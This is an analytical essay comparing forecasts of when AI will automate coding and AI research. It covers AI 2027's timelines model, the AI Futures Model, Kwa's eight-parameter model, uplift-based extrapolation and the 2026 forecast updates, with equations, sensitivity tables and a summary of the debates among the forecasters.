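Its other argument applies to earlier stages. Short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, while long ones depend on planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing mistakes. These skills are used repeatedly within a project and carry over to other projects, so improving them should help with many long tasks at once. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore take less progress than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

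Lifland tested the curve against his intuitions about how hard different jumps are. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. Comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years implied about 30%. By his estimates, the model's constant 10% is too high for short horizons and too low for long ones. He expects substantial acceleration to begin between horizons of weeks and months.

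Titotal also pointed out that the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, all the doublings together take

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

however many there are. A model that starts in April 2025 reaches an infinite horizon by the beginning of 2029, whether its starting horizon is 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The AI Futures Project replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. The curve would then keep its shape and move to a later date.

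This answers the objection about the starting point, but the required horizon still hardly matters. Reaching Lifland's ten-year horizon takes 37 of the 45 months, and requiring a million years instead would add only about seven months. The uncertainty about how long a horizon SC needs therefore has little influence on the result in almost half of the original simulations.

Past measurements don't settle the dispute. Titotal found that the superexponential curve fitted the measurements poorly once the model's speedup was included. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to the interpolation error, which also distorted the model's projection of the speedup into the past. With the error corrected, the superexponential curve fits much better and the exponential one worse. The AI Futures Project calls the improvement partly luck, since nobody had tested the fit before publication, and it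 doesn't treat the recent acceleration as strong evidence either.

A chart that AI 2027's team shared widely added to the confusion. Its curve came from a simplified formula, in which each doubling was 15% easier than the last, rather than from the timelines model. Another coding error made the curve rise faster in 2025 than intended. The AI Futures Project apologised for the error and now shows actual model trajectories beside the original curve. It notes that new AI models would have looked further ahead of the forecast if the chart had used a typical trajectory.

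Results from late 2026 provide a better test. METR's November update implies a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, it is now between 7 and 10 hours. Lifland's medians give the following 80% horizons for the same month:

| Research speedup | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 5 hours | 11 hours |
| Rises to 8.5, intended path | 7 hours | 35 hours |
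| Rises to 8.5, path in the code | 12 hours | more than a year |

The result best fits exponential growth with the intended speedup, though superexponential growth with no speedup fits nearly as well. It is well below both versions that combine superexponential growth with a rising speedup. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which moved some horizons by half, so the comparison can't show which of the closer versions is right. It is also too early to test Lifland's expectation that the acceleration begins at horizons of weeks or months. In a broader comparison in 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted.

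## The AI Futures Model and its later dates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of AI 2027's methods with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its developers still expected AI to automate AI development and still relied mainly on METR's time horizons, but they now assumed that AI would speed up research much less before it could do all the coding. With Lifland's median parameters, the date for the superhuman coder (SC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Because this change came from forecasters who believed AI would speed up AI research, comparing their two models shows how much their early dates depended on the size of that speedup.

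The new model's main milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human coders than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's test imagines a present-day company that has the AI but no human coders. The AI, which can use 5% of the company's compute, qualifies if work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. Unlike SC, AC doesn't have to work 30 times faster than the best engineer, so it arrives earlier.

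### How time horizons set the requirement

The model measures AI's ability by effective compute, so it requires an estimate of how much effective compute AC takes. A developer explains the method in the comments on the forum version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model simulates progress with human researchers alone, which gives an amount of effective compute for each date on METR's trend. It then extends the relation between effective compute and time horizon until the horizon is long enough for AC. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected this calculation to account for the help AI was already giving researchers.

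Kokotajlo originally thought AC needed an 80% time horizon of three years, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. Another parameter sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is compared with the last. If it is 1, every doubling takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, and the horizon grows exponentially in the logarithm of effective compute. If it is below 1, each doubling takes a smaller proportional increase than the one before, and growth is superexponential.

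Superexponential growth therefore lowers the effective compute that AC requires. The research speedup makes effective compute grow faster without changing that requirement, so it is possible to estimate the speedup's effect without settling how horizons will grow.

### From automated coding to faster research

Kwa summarised the model's equations in the same forum discussion. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve must match how much AI currently helps programmers and reach 100% at the AC requirement.

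Coding tasks substitute for one another only weakly. The model uses the same kind of production function as Davidson's, but with ρ at −2 instead of −0.5. If AI can do half of the tasks in unlimited quantity, coding labour rises by a factor of at most

1/(1 − 0.5)^1.5 ≈ 2.8.

Davidson's best guess for ρ gives 8, and Amdahl's law gives 2. The model also takes roughly the square root of coding labour to allow for the losses from working in parallel, so a hundred times as much labour gets the coding done about ten times as fast.

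Faster coding then combines with experiment compute to determine how many useful experiments the company can run:

X = (α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

L is coding labour after the square root is taken, K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and α sets the weight of compute. If ρ were zero, unlimited coding labour would allow unlimited progress with a fixed number of chips. Because ρ is about −0.155, there is a ceiling on the rate of research. The forecasters' 90% interval for that ceiling runs from 2 to 201 times the present rate.

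The table shows the research speedup this formula gives when experiment compute is held fixed. The middle ceiling, 20, is the geometric mean of the interval's endpoints.

| Coding labour multiplied by | Speed of coding | Research speedup, ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
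| 100 | 10 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The first row uses Lifland's median estimate of AI's help around the end of 2025. With the middle ceiling, its research speedup is 1.1, the same as Lifland reports for the full model. The third row corresponds to AC. According to the AI Futures Project, coding uplift at AC is 32 in the median case of the August 2026 version, which can also set the AC requirement from coding uplift or revenue. So with these central values, AI that does all of a company's coding speeds up research by a factor of less than two, because the company still has to wait for experiments.

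AI can also improve research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces the judgement of any researcher whose taste is worse than its own. This has little effect at first. Under the model's assumed lognormal distribution of taste, an AI with the median researcher's taste raises the company's average by only about 12%. In Kokotajlo's run, AI reaches that level around May 2030, when coding is about ten times as fast.

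The model multiplies taste by experiment output to get research effort. Software efficiency then grows according to the equation for diminishing returns, with β at about 0.3 in Lifland's median case. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more coding and improves AI's taste.

Together, coding and taste give a research speedup of about 2 at AC. AI 2027's timelines model assumed 8.5 at SC. Part of this difference is expected because SC is a harder milestone, but the new model also has a much lower speedup in the years before either milestone.

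### The five-year shift

The AI Futures Project divides the move from January 2027 to December 2031 into four parts, all rounded to whole years:

| Change to the model | Delay to SC |
|---|---|
| Automation has less effect before SC | about 2 years |
| Experiment compute limits research | about 1 year |
| Staff and compute grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Updated parameters | about 1 year |

The first two changes reduce how much AI speeds up research. First, automation has less effect, partly because the new model includes diminishing returns, which AI 2027's original model left out. Second, the new model assumes less help from AI between today and SC. About half of that reduction comes from fixing an interpolation bug in the old code, and the rest comes from a more pessimistic view of how useful AI will be before SC.

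Experiment compute counts as part of the speedup because it limits how much the company gains from extra coding labour. The original model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so compute never limited what automated coders could contribute. However, some of this year of delay may have a different cause, because once research depends on compute, slower growth in compute also slows research by people.

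The other two changes would delay SC even if AI never helped with research. A company that hires fewer people and buys fewer chips makes slower progress whatever tools its staff use. The updated parameters mostly describe how time horizons grow. About 0.6 years of that delay arises because 80% horizons grew more slowly than Lifland's earlier medians implied.

So assuming a smaller speedup accounts for two to three of the five years. Adding only that delay to the old date would put SC between early 2029 and early 2030. These figures are approximate because each change delays SC more when the others have already pushed the date into years of slower growth.

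One participant in the forum discussion doubted that slower growth in investment will slow AI down so soon, and argued that extrapolating in a straight line against time had predicted Moore's law better than extrapolating against the semiconductor industry's revenue and investment. Another pointed to a comparison of 62 technologies, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. Time and cumulative production usually give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. The forecasts would diverge if AI investment slowed sharply, which is the case in question here.

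### AC with the speedup removed

The announcement gives no date for AC with AI's help removed or frozen, but the published parameters allow an estimate. The calculation below uses the diminishing-returns equation with β = 0.315. At the human-only pace, software efficiency initially improves fivefold a year. Staff and compute follow the schedule in METR's simple model, which approximates the AI Futures Model's compute growth after 2030. Growth in both staff and compute slows at the start of that year. The research speedup rises from 1.1 at the start of 2026 to 2 at AC.

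The third row matches Lifland's model median of late 2030 by construction. The other rows show when AI would reach the same effective compute with different speedups.

| Research speedup | AC |
|---|---|
| Removed | summer 2031 |
| Frozen at 1.1 | spring 2031 |
| Rises to 2 | late 2030 |
| Rises to 8.5 | end of 2029 |

Removing the speedup delays AC by only about eight months. By late 2030, AI's help has made software about four times as efficient as it would otherwise be. Human researchers and additional chips could make up that difference in eight months, because together they still multiply effective compute more than sevenfold each year.

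The delay varies with the assumption about experiments but doesn't become very long. Removing the speedup delays AC by about three months if the ceiling on research is 2, and by about thirteen months if it is 201. If AC weren't due until 2040, the delay would be a little over a year, because the numbers of staff and chips would be growing more slowly by then.

In AI 2027's superexponential case, removing the speedup from the published code delayed SC by nearly two years. In the new model, most of that effect is gone, at least up to AC. Even with AI 2027's final speedup of 8.5, the calculation brings AC forward by only about a year and a half compared with no AI help. The gain is small because of diminishing returns and because much of the speedup comes too late to save much time.

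These figures don't account for possible correlations between the inputs, and they cover only the time until automated coding (AC). AI's help matters more after AC, when its research taste improves beyond the human range.

### Sensitivity to the growth of time horizons

When Kokotajlo reran the model with exponential growth in time horizons and left the other parameters alone, AC moved from 2029 to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months as well, roughly the recent rate, AC arrived in 2030. A participant in the forum discussion tried similar changes from the website's default settings, which were then Lifland's. Making each doubling only 1% easier than the last put AC in January 2040. Keeping the default superexponential growth but slowing the present doubling time to 9.5 months gave almost the same date, December 2039.

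The dates below combine these published runs with the estimates from the previous table. Kokotajlo's parameters required a three-year horizon and Lifland's required a 125-year one, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable.

| Parameters | Change | AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | none | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | exponential growth | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | exponential growth, doubling every 4 months | 2030 |
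| Lifland | none | late 2030 |
| Lifland | speedup removed (estimate) | summer 2031 |
| Lifland | nearly exponential growth | January 2040 |
| Lifland | doubling every 9.5 months | December 2039 |

The assumption about how horizons grow therefore affects AC far more than the research speedup does. In METR's note on its simpler model, Kwa reports that changing the parameter for superexponential growth can move AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa considers time horizon too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, and prefers to measure how much AI helps people work.

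Lifland's date is especially sensitive because the required horizon is so long. Going from three years to 125 takes 5.4 more doublings, which add two and a half years at 5.5 months each, not counting any slowdown in the growth of staff or chips. If each doubling from a half-hour horizon onward is 10% easier than the last, the same 5.4 doublings add only about half a year.

Superexponential growth also matters more than it did in AI 2027's model. With the old model's median parameters, switching to exponential growth delayed SC by 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028. Kokotajlo's similar change to the new model delays AC by five years. The old model's large research speedup shortened the time needed for the extra doublings. The new model's speedup is smaller, and a later AC date falls in years when staff and compute grow more slowly.

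The five-year delay may overstate the effect of rejecting superexponential growth. Kokotajlo doubts the other parameters should stay fixed, because someone who expects exponential growth probably interprets long horizons differently. For example, an AI with an 80% horizon of a few months might be able to replace a company's coders. Kwa thinks even a three-year horizon is far more than AI would need before experiments and research taste became the main limits. Kokotajlo agrees that requiring a 125-year horizon is excessive. A lower requirement would make the exponential date much earlier but barely change the superexponential one.

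### The case for superexponential growth

Kokotajlo supports superexponential growth with a toy model, which one reader restated in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement. Suppose that what a person achieves on a project rises in a straight line with time, h₀ + h·t, and that AI follows another line, a₀ + a·t. AI starts ahead because it knows more and works faster at first, but the person makes better use of additional time. The person catches up at

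t = (a₀ − h₀)/(h − a).

This is AI's time horizon in the toy model. As AI gets better at long projects, a approaches h and the horizon grows without limit. Halving the difference between a and h doubles the horizon, so if a improves steadily, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The reader, a physicist, objected that achievement doesn't rise in a straight line. Giving AI more computing time on a problem usually brings smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none. The reader also argued that AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to replace programmers. Someone who writes software for a quarter of a 40-year career spends ten years on it, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks can do more than any individual. The second objection seems stronger for forecasting AC, because it applies even if horizons eventually become infinite.

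Another participant in the forum discussion questioned whether faster growth in horizons should bring AC forward. Superexponential growth could mean that a given increase in ability produces a larger increase in METR's measure. The ability needed to automate coding would then stay the same, and AC would arrive at a longer horizon than the forecasters expect. Lifland replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that AI can do the coding. This is reasonable if success on METR's tasks carries over to work inside an AI company. If it doesn't, the required horizon should be longer when growth is superexponential, and faster growth would bring AC forward by less.

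The recent acceleration in METR's trend doesn't resolve this. Kokotajlo leans toward attributing it to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, partly because other benchmarks sped up as well. The acceleration is also weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. A forum participant noted that the growth rate of Epoch AI's broad index of AI capabilities had nearly doubled in 2024, well before AI could have helped researchers much. Lifland's parameters fit that view, since they put the research speedup at only 1.1 almost two years later.

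### The December 2025 forecasts

Press reports often exaggerated how much the forecasts had changed since AI 2027 by comparing different kinds of date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the most likely year for a milestone, the median date across many simulations, and the date from a single run with every parameter at its median. Several newspapers compared the old forecast's most likely year, 2027, with the date from the new model's single run. The five-year shift in the SC date comes from comparing single runs of both models, so it fairly measures how the modelling changed, but not how much either forecaster's overall view changed.

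Lifland's median date for AC from the model was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Lifland's forecast for AI 2027 had also been later than the date from that project's model, and the later date now looked more accurate.

Kokotajlo's forecast was earlier. The forum version of the announcement puts his AC median at 2030, a year later than the model's, but the current blog version puts it at the same date as the model's. The update published the following April gives his median as late 2029. When a reader praised the shift from 2027 to 2031 as honest, Kokotajlo replied that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029. He noted that the model clashed with his intuition that AC was less than five years away, and he mostly deferred to the model.

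Their medians for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at almost all intellectual work, had also moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Lifland attributes the first two years of that move to corrections in the old timelines model and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

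### The April 2026 update

The forecasts moved back toward earlier dates within months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's AC median went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The December announcement had given Lifland's earlier median as mid-2032.)

The main reason was faster growth in time horizons. METR's revised task set had made the trend steeper, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast growth since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon AC requires from three years to one.

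If the time from January 2026 to each median shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to autumn 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to early 2031. By this rough calculation, the shorter doubling time explains about a year of each shift. The lower requirement and the new models' higher starting horizons can account for the remaining few months of Kokotajlo's shift. Lifland's remaining half-year must come from the new data and other adjustments.

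The AI Futures Project also cites evidence outside METR's tests. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Events were moving about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and at that pace AC would arrive in 2028. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted automated research even sooner, but the forecasters gave this little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

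The update brought AC forward by more than a year because AI was improving faster than the forecasters had expected, whatever the cause. It didn't depend on a larger research speedup, and it made only a minor change to the estimate of AI's current help with coding. METR's later estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time, from November 2026, supports moving AC forward.

The forecasters still had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up research. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's December announcement, Kokotajlo said he wanted real-world measurements of the speedup before full automation, so he could compare them with the model's predictions and adjust its parameters.

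## Forecasts that extrapolate the speedup itself

In the earlier models, a compute requirement or a time horizon defines the milestone, and AI's help with research affects how quickly it is reached. Two forecasts from 2026 use AI's help to define the milestone as well. Kwa's simple model, which METR published in February, forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research tasks. The AI Futures Project's uplift method, from August, forecasts when programmers will work about twenty times as fast with AI as without it. Both start from an estimate of how much AI helps today, so lowering that estimate also increases the progress needed to reach the milestone.

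### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. METR's note on the result gives two equations. The first describes software efficiency S:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β).

This is the earlier equation for diminishing returns, with research effort written out. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute add to research.

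The second equation gives the automated share:

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E)).

C·S is effective compute, E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses to fit time horizons. v sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Once AI does most of the work, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates a roughly constant fraction of the remaining work, so f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

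Kwa deliberately made three conservative assumptions. The model doesn't use time horizons, so it can't include superexponential growth in them. It also assumes that AI never automates all of the research, and that tasks can't substitute for one another, so the gain from automation follows Amdahl's law.

The model assumes that labour and compute combine in a way that puts no ceiling on research speed, which favours earlier dates. The AI Futures Model includes a ceiling. Kwa argues that this makes little difference, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. Lifland accepted the simplification for a model that never reaches full automation.

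Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses, which he took from other timelines models and from asking around.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold (1/v from 1.5 to 4.2) |
| Diminishing returns to research (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of research inputs, α/(α + ζ) | 12% to 35% |
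| Combined returns to labour and compute (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |

In the model, software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, and staff and compute grow quickly until about 2030 and more slowly after that. Kwa draws each parameter independently from its range and runs the model many times. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, given as late 2032 in one place in the note and mid-2032 in another.

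### Which inputs move the 2032 date

Kwa's sensitivity analysis fixes one parameter at a time and lets the others vary. The date is delayed most by stronger diminishing returns and by capability converting more slowly into automation, while the other parameters have modest effects. Even with β at 0.9, the median is 2034. Slower conversion alone pushes the median into 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute.

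Labour's share has little effect, which is surprising in a model about automating labour. Kwa's explanation is that both inputs grow quickly, labour through automation and compute through new chips, so shifting weight between them changes little. The equations also give automation a small effect on research. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour, but at the midpoints of the ranges α is only 0.21, and research speeds up by a factor of

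100^0.21 ≈ 2.6.

The factor is between about 1.6 and 5 across the full ranges. With the same midpoints, the research speedup in January 2026 comes out at 1.1, which matches Lifland's estimate for the AI Futures Model.

Most of the growth in research output comes from added compute. Kwa reports that output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most runs. At the midpoints, it rises about 850-fold, with compute multiplying output by roughly 130, additional staff by 2, and further automation by 3.

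Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down. He uses "a wall" to mean that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful new things to spend on. His model already includes the slowdown in compute and staff, so only the other two conditions would depart from its assumptions.

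### Why the trend arrives before the model

A forecaster could ignore the first equation and simply assume that today's growth continues. Compute grows 2.6 times a year and software efficiency 5 times, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At the midpoints, automation has to rise from 37.5% to 99%. On the logistic curve, this takes an increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute of

2.85 · (ln 99 − ln 0.6) ≈ 14.6,

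where 2.85 is the middle value of 1/v, and 99 and 0.6 are the odds that correspond to 99% and 37.5%. The logarithm rises by ln 13, or about 2.57, each year. The wait from January 2026 is therefore about 5.7 years, and 99% automation arrives in autumn 2031.

This is nearly a year before the model's median, even though the model includes research feedback. METR did not publish a run without the feedback, so the other dates below come from solving the model's equations at the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, with any slowdown in staff and chips starting in 2030.

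| Run | Staff and chips keep growing at today's rate | Staff and chips slow from 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend continuation | September 2031 | September 2031 |
| Research feedback | December 2031 | August 2032 |
| Speedup frozen at 1.1 | June 2032 | May 2033 |
| Speedup removed | July 2032 | June 2033 |

Extrapolating the trend gives an earlier date than the model because research effort in the model grows too slowly to sustain the trend. With β at 0.65, research effort must grow about 2.8-fold a year to keep software growing fivefold a year. Growth in staff and chips raises it only 2.2-fold a year. Automation adds about 7% a year at first and almost 20% by 2030, still too little to close the gap. Software growth drops to about 4.4-fold a year by the start of 2030, and to less than threefold by mid-2032, after growth in staff and chips slows.

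In this model, AI's help partly offsets diminishing returns and slower growth in staff and chips, and progress never exceeds its present rate. Removing that help delays 99% automation by about ten months. A forecaster who extrapolates today's growth rate gets an earlier date without mentioning AI's help, but has to assume that something keeps software growing fivefold a year.

The trend date is also uncertain. Varying v across Kwa's range gives dates from the end of 2028 to spring 2034. Lowering the share of tasks that AI could do in January 2026 from 50% to 25% moves the date from early 2031 to spring 2032.

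### How confident the model should be

Lifland objected that the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output. Lifland also doubted that measurements of AI's help would give narrower forecasts than time horizons do, because there was so little evidence about how much AI currently helped or the shape of the trend. The two agreed that such measurements could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026.

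Kwa argued in defence that the recent past already rules out slow automation. If AI did at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the automation curve must be fairly steep. The 37.5% figure corresponds to 1.6 times as much labour, a multiplier Kwa took from the AI Futures Project's website. Lifland replied that the website was out of date and the multiplier should have been 1.8.

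That small correction has a large effect. If automation continues along the logistic curve at the same rate as in its rise from 20% to 37.5%, it reaches 99% in autumn 2031. A multiplier of 1.8 instead of 1.6 means that AI did 44% of the tasks instead of 37.5%. The same extrapolation then gives early 2030, because the higher estimate raises both the starting point and the slope. Nobody could measure AI's help precisely enough to tell 1.6 from 1.8.

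Kwa thinks the model probably can't be tested against earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Later evidence suggests that the model is too slow. In July 2026, Kwa estimated that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Treated as a labour multiplier, this implies 60% automation, which the model, run with midpoint values, reaches only in early 2027. Automation is probably even further ahead of the model than this, because the conversion ignores that speeding up staff helps more than adding staff.

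### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project made AI's present help its preferred basis for forecasting the Automated Coder (AC) in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the extra speed programmers get from AI, meaning coding uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at AC and D is the doubling time, the wait is

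T = D · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed (the uplift minus 1). The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that puts AC in May 2028.

His figure of 2 is a compromise between a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. The other rows in this table use the same formula with different inputs.

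| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Wait | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months | autumn 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 42 months | early 2030 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 15 months | late 2027 |

The shorter doubling time in the last row comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. AI Futures Project forecasters lengthened it to about three and a half months because the model behind the second survey, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual rate of progress. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly.

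Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they all exaggerate the extra speed by the same constant factor, the error does not change the doubling time, but it does change the starting point. Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 matches the later survey if the staff overstated their extra speed threefold. If they overstated it ninefold, today's uplift would be 1.33, and AC would arrive eight months later.

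The uplift required for AC matters less. Using the full AI Futures Model's figure of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about which time horizon AC requires.

### What a lower speedup means here

In AI 2027's model, the date hardly changed when AI was assumed to give no help in 2025 instead of speeding up research by a factor of 1.1. In the uplift method, lowering the estimate of today's coding uplift from 2 to 1.04 delays AC by almost two years. This is because an AI that helps programmers less is further from being able to replace them, and each halving of the extra speed adds one doubling time to the wait. Slower research doesn't contribute to the delay, since the simple formula contains no research feedback.

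Freezing the speedup also means something different in these forecasts, because if coding uplift stayed at 2, it would never reach 20 and AC would never arrive. Testing how much AC depends on research feedback requires letting AI become more useful to programmers while limiting how much their faster coding speeds up research.

In the AI Futures Model, with its middle ceiling on research speed, doubling the speed of coding makes research about 1.3 times as fast, and the research speedup reaches about 2 at AC. As a rough calculation, if software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress is now about 15% faster than it would be without AI. Kokotajlo's figure of 21 months is based on this pace continuing. Without AI's effect on research, the wait would be about 24 months, and if the research speedup rose from 1.3 to 2 along the way, it would be about 19 months.

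The feedback therefore changes the date by about five months, and diminishing returns would make that change smaller. Using the study's lowest estimate of present uplift (1.04) instead of the survey's (4) changes the date by 31 months. So most of the disagreement about AC in this method is about how much AI already helps programmers.

### Three ways to anchor the forecast

The forecasters also use uplift, as an alternative to time horizons, to set the effective compute that AC requires in the full AI Futures Model. They specify today's uplift and its doubling time, which determine how quickly AI takes over coding tasks as effective compute grows. The model then calculates when AI could do all of them. The extra speed still grows almost exponentially at first, then faster than that close to AC, because AI in the model can master every coding task.

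A third anchor is revenue. The forecasters relate the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and guess what revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which has recently risen about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow soon and use a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

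The forecasters give uplift the most weight because they find it easiest to say how much uplift AC implies. Time horizons are easier to measure, but the forecasters disagree about how they will grow. Revenue depends partly on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers. One reader pointed out that customers' pilot projects and supplier-financed deals could raise revenue without any gain in ability. According to the AI Futures Project's website, Kokotajlo gives the uplift anchor a weight of 49.9%. Used alone, that anchor puts AC in October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. This is seven months earlier than the date the simple formula gives with his medians, partly because the full model includes the acceleration near AC.

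All three anchors gave similar dates for AC, which surprised the authors and made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for each anchor, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. All three anchors also rely on the same projection of effective compute, so an error in that projection would affect them all.

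Readers also questioned whether coding uplift can show when a company could do without programmers. A programmer might work 32 times as fast with AI and still be indispensable, because someone has to plan the software and notice when it is wrong. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable proxy for how much is left. That works while the remaining tasks resemble those AI has already taken over. If the last few depend on judgment that AI lacks, uplift could pass 20 well before AC. It could also level off below 20 because people can't review code any faster.

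The final forecasts combine the anchors with each author's adjustments. They assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, without a government-imposed slowdown.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | Median | 90% chance of AC by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

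Kokotajlo's median was about half a year earlier than the mid-2028 date the AI Futures Project published for him in April, and Lifland's was earlier than mid-2030 by a similar amount. Kokotajlo adjusted the model's date by only one month, because comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario suggested mid-2027. Lifland again moved the model's date later, for the same reasons as in December. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%.

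### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again because new evidence suggested a much larger speedup. The evidence came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

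Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer from these figures that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. If software accounts for half to two thirds of progress, an overall factor of 1.7 implies a research speedup of 2 to 2.4. The AI Futures Model had projected a research speedup of about 2 only when AC arrived.

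The update forecasts a later milestone than AC, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company would rather have such an AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. By November, all the authors had concluded, using several methods, that it would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

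| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent gains in AI's research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI multiplies their labour | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

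The first row is close to a run with the speedup frozen at its newly measured level, and it still gives SAR in 2027. The last row adds further research feedback and gives a date five to seven months earlier. Feedback explains only part of that difference, because the runs that pass the filter also tend to start with better research taste. So the 2027 forecast mostly reflects how fast AI is already improving, including AI's present contribution, and doesn't depend on the speedup growing.

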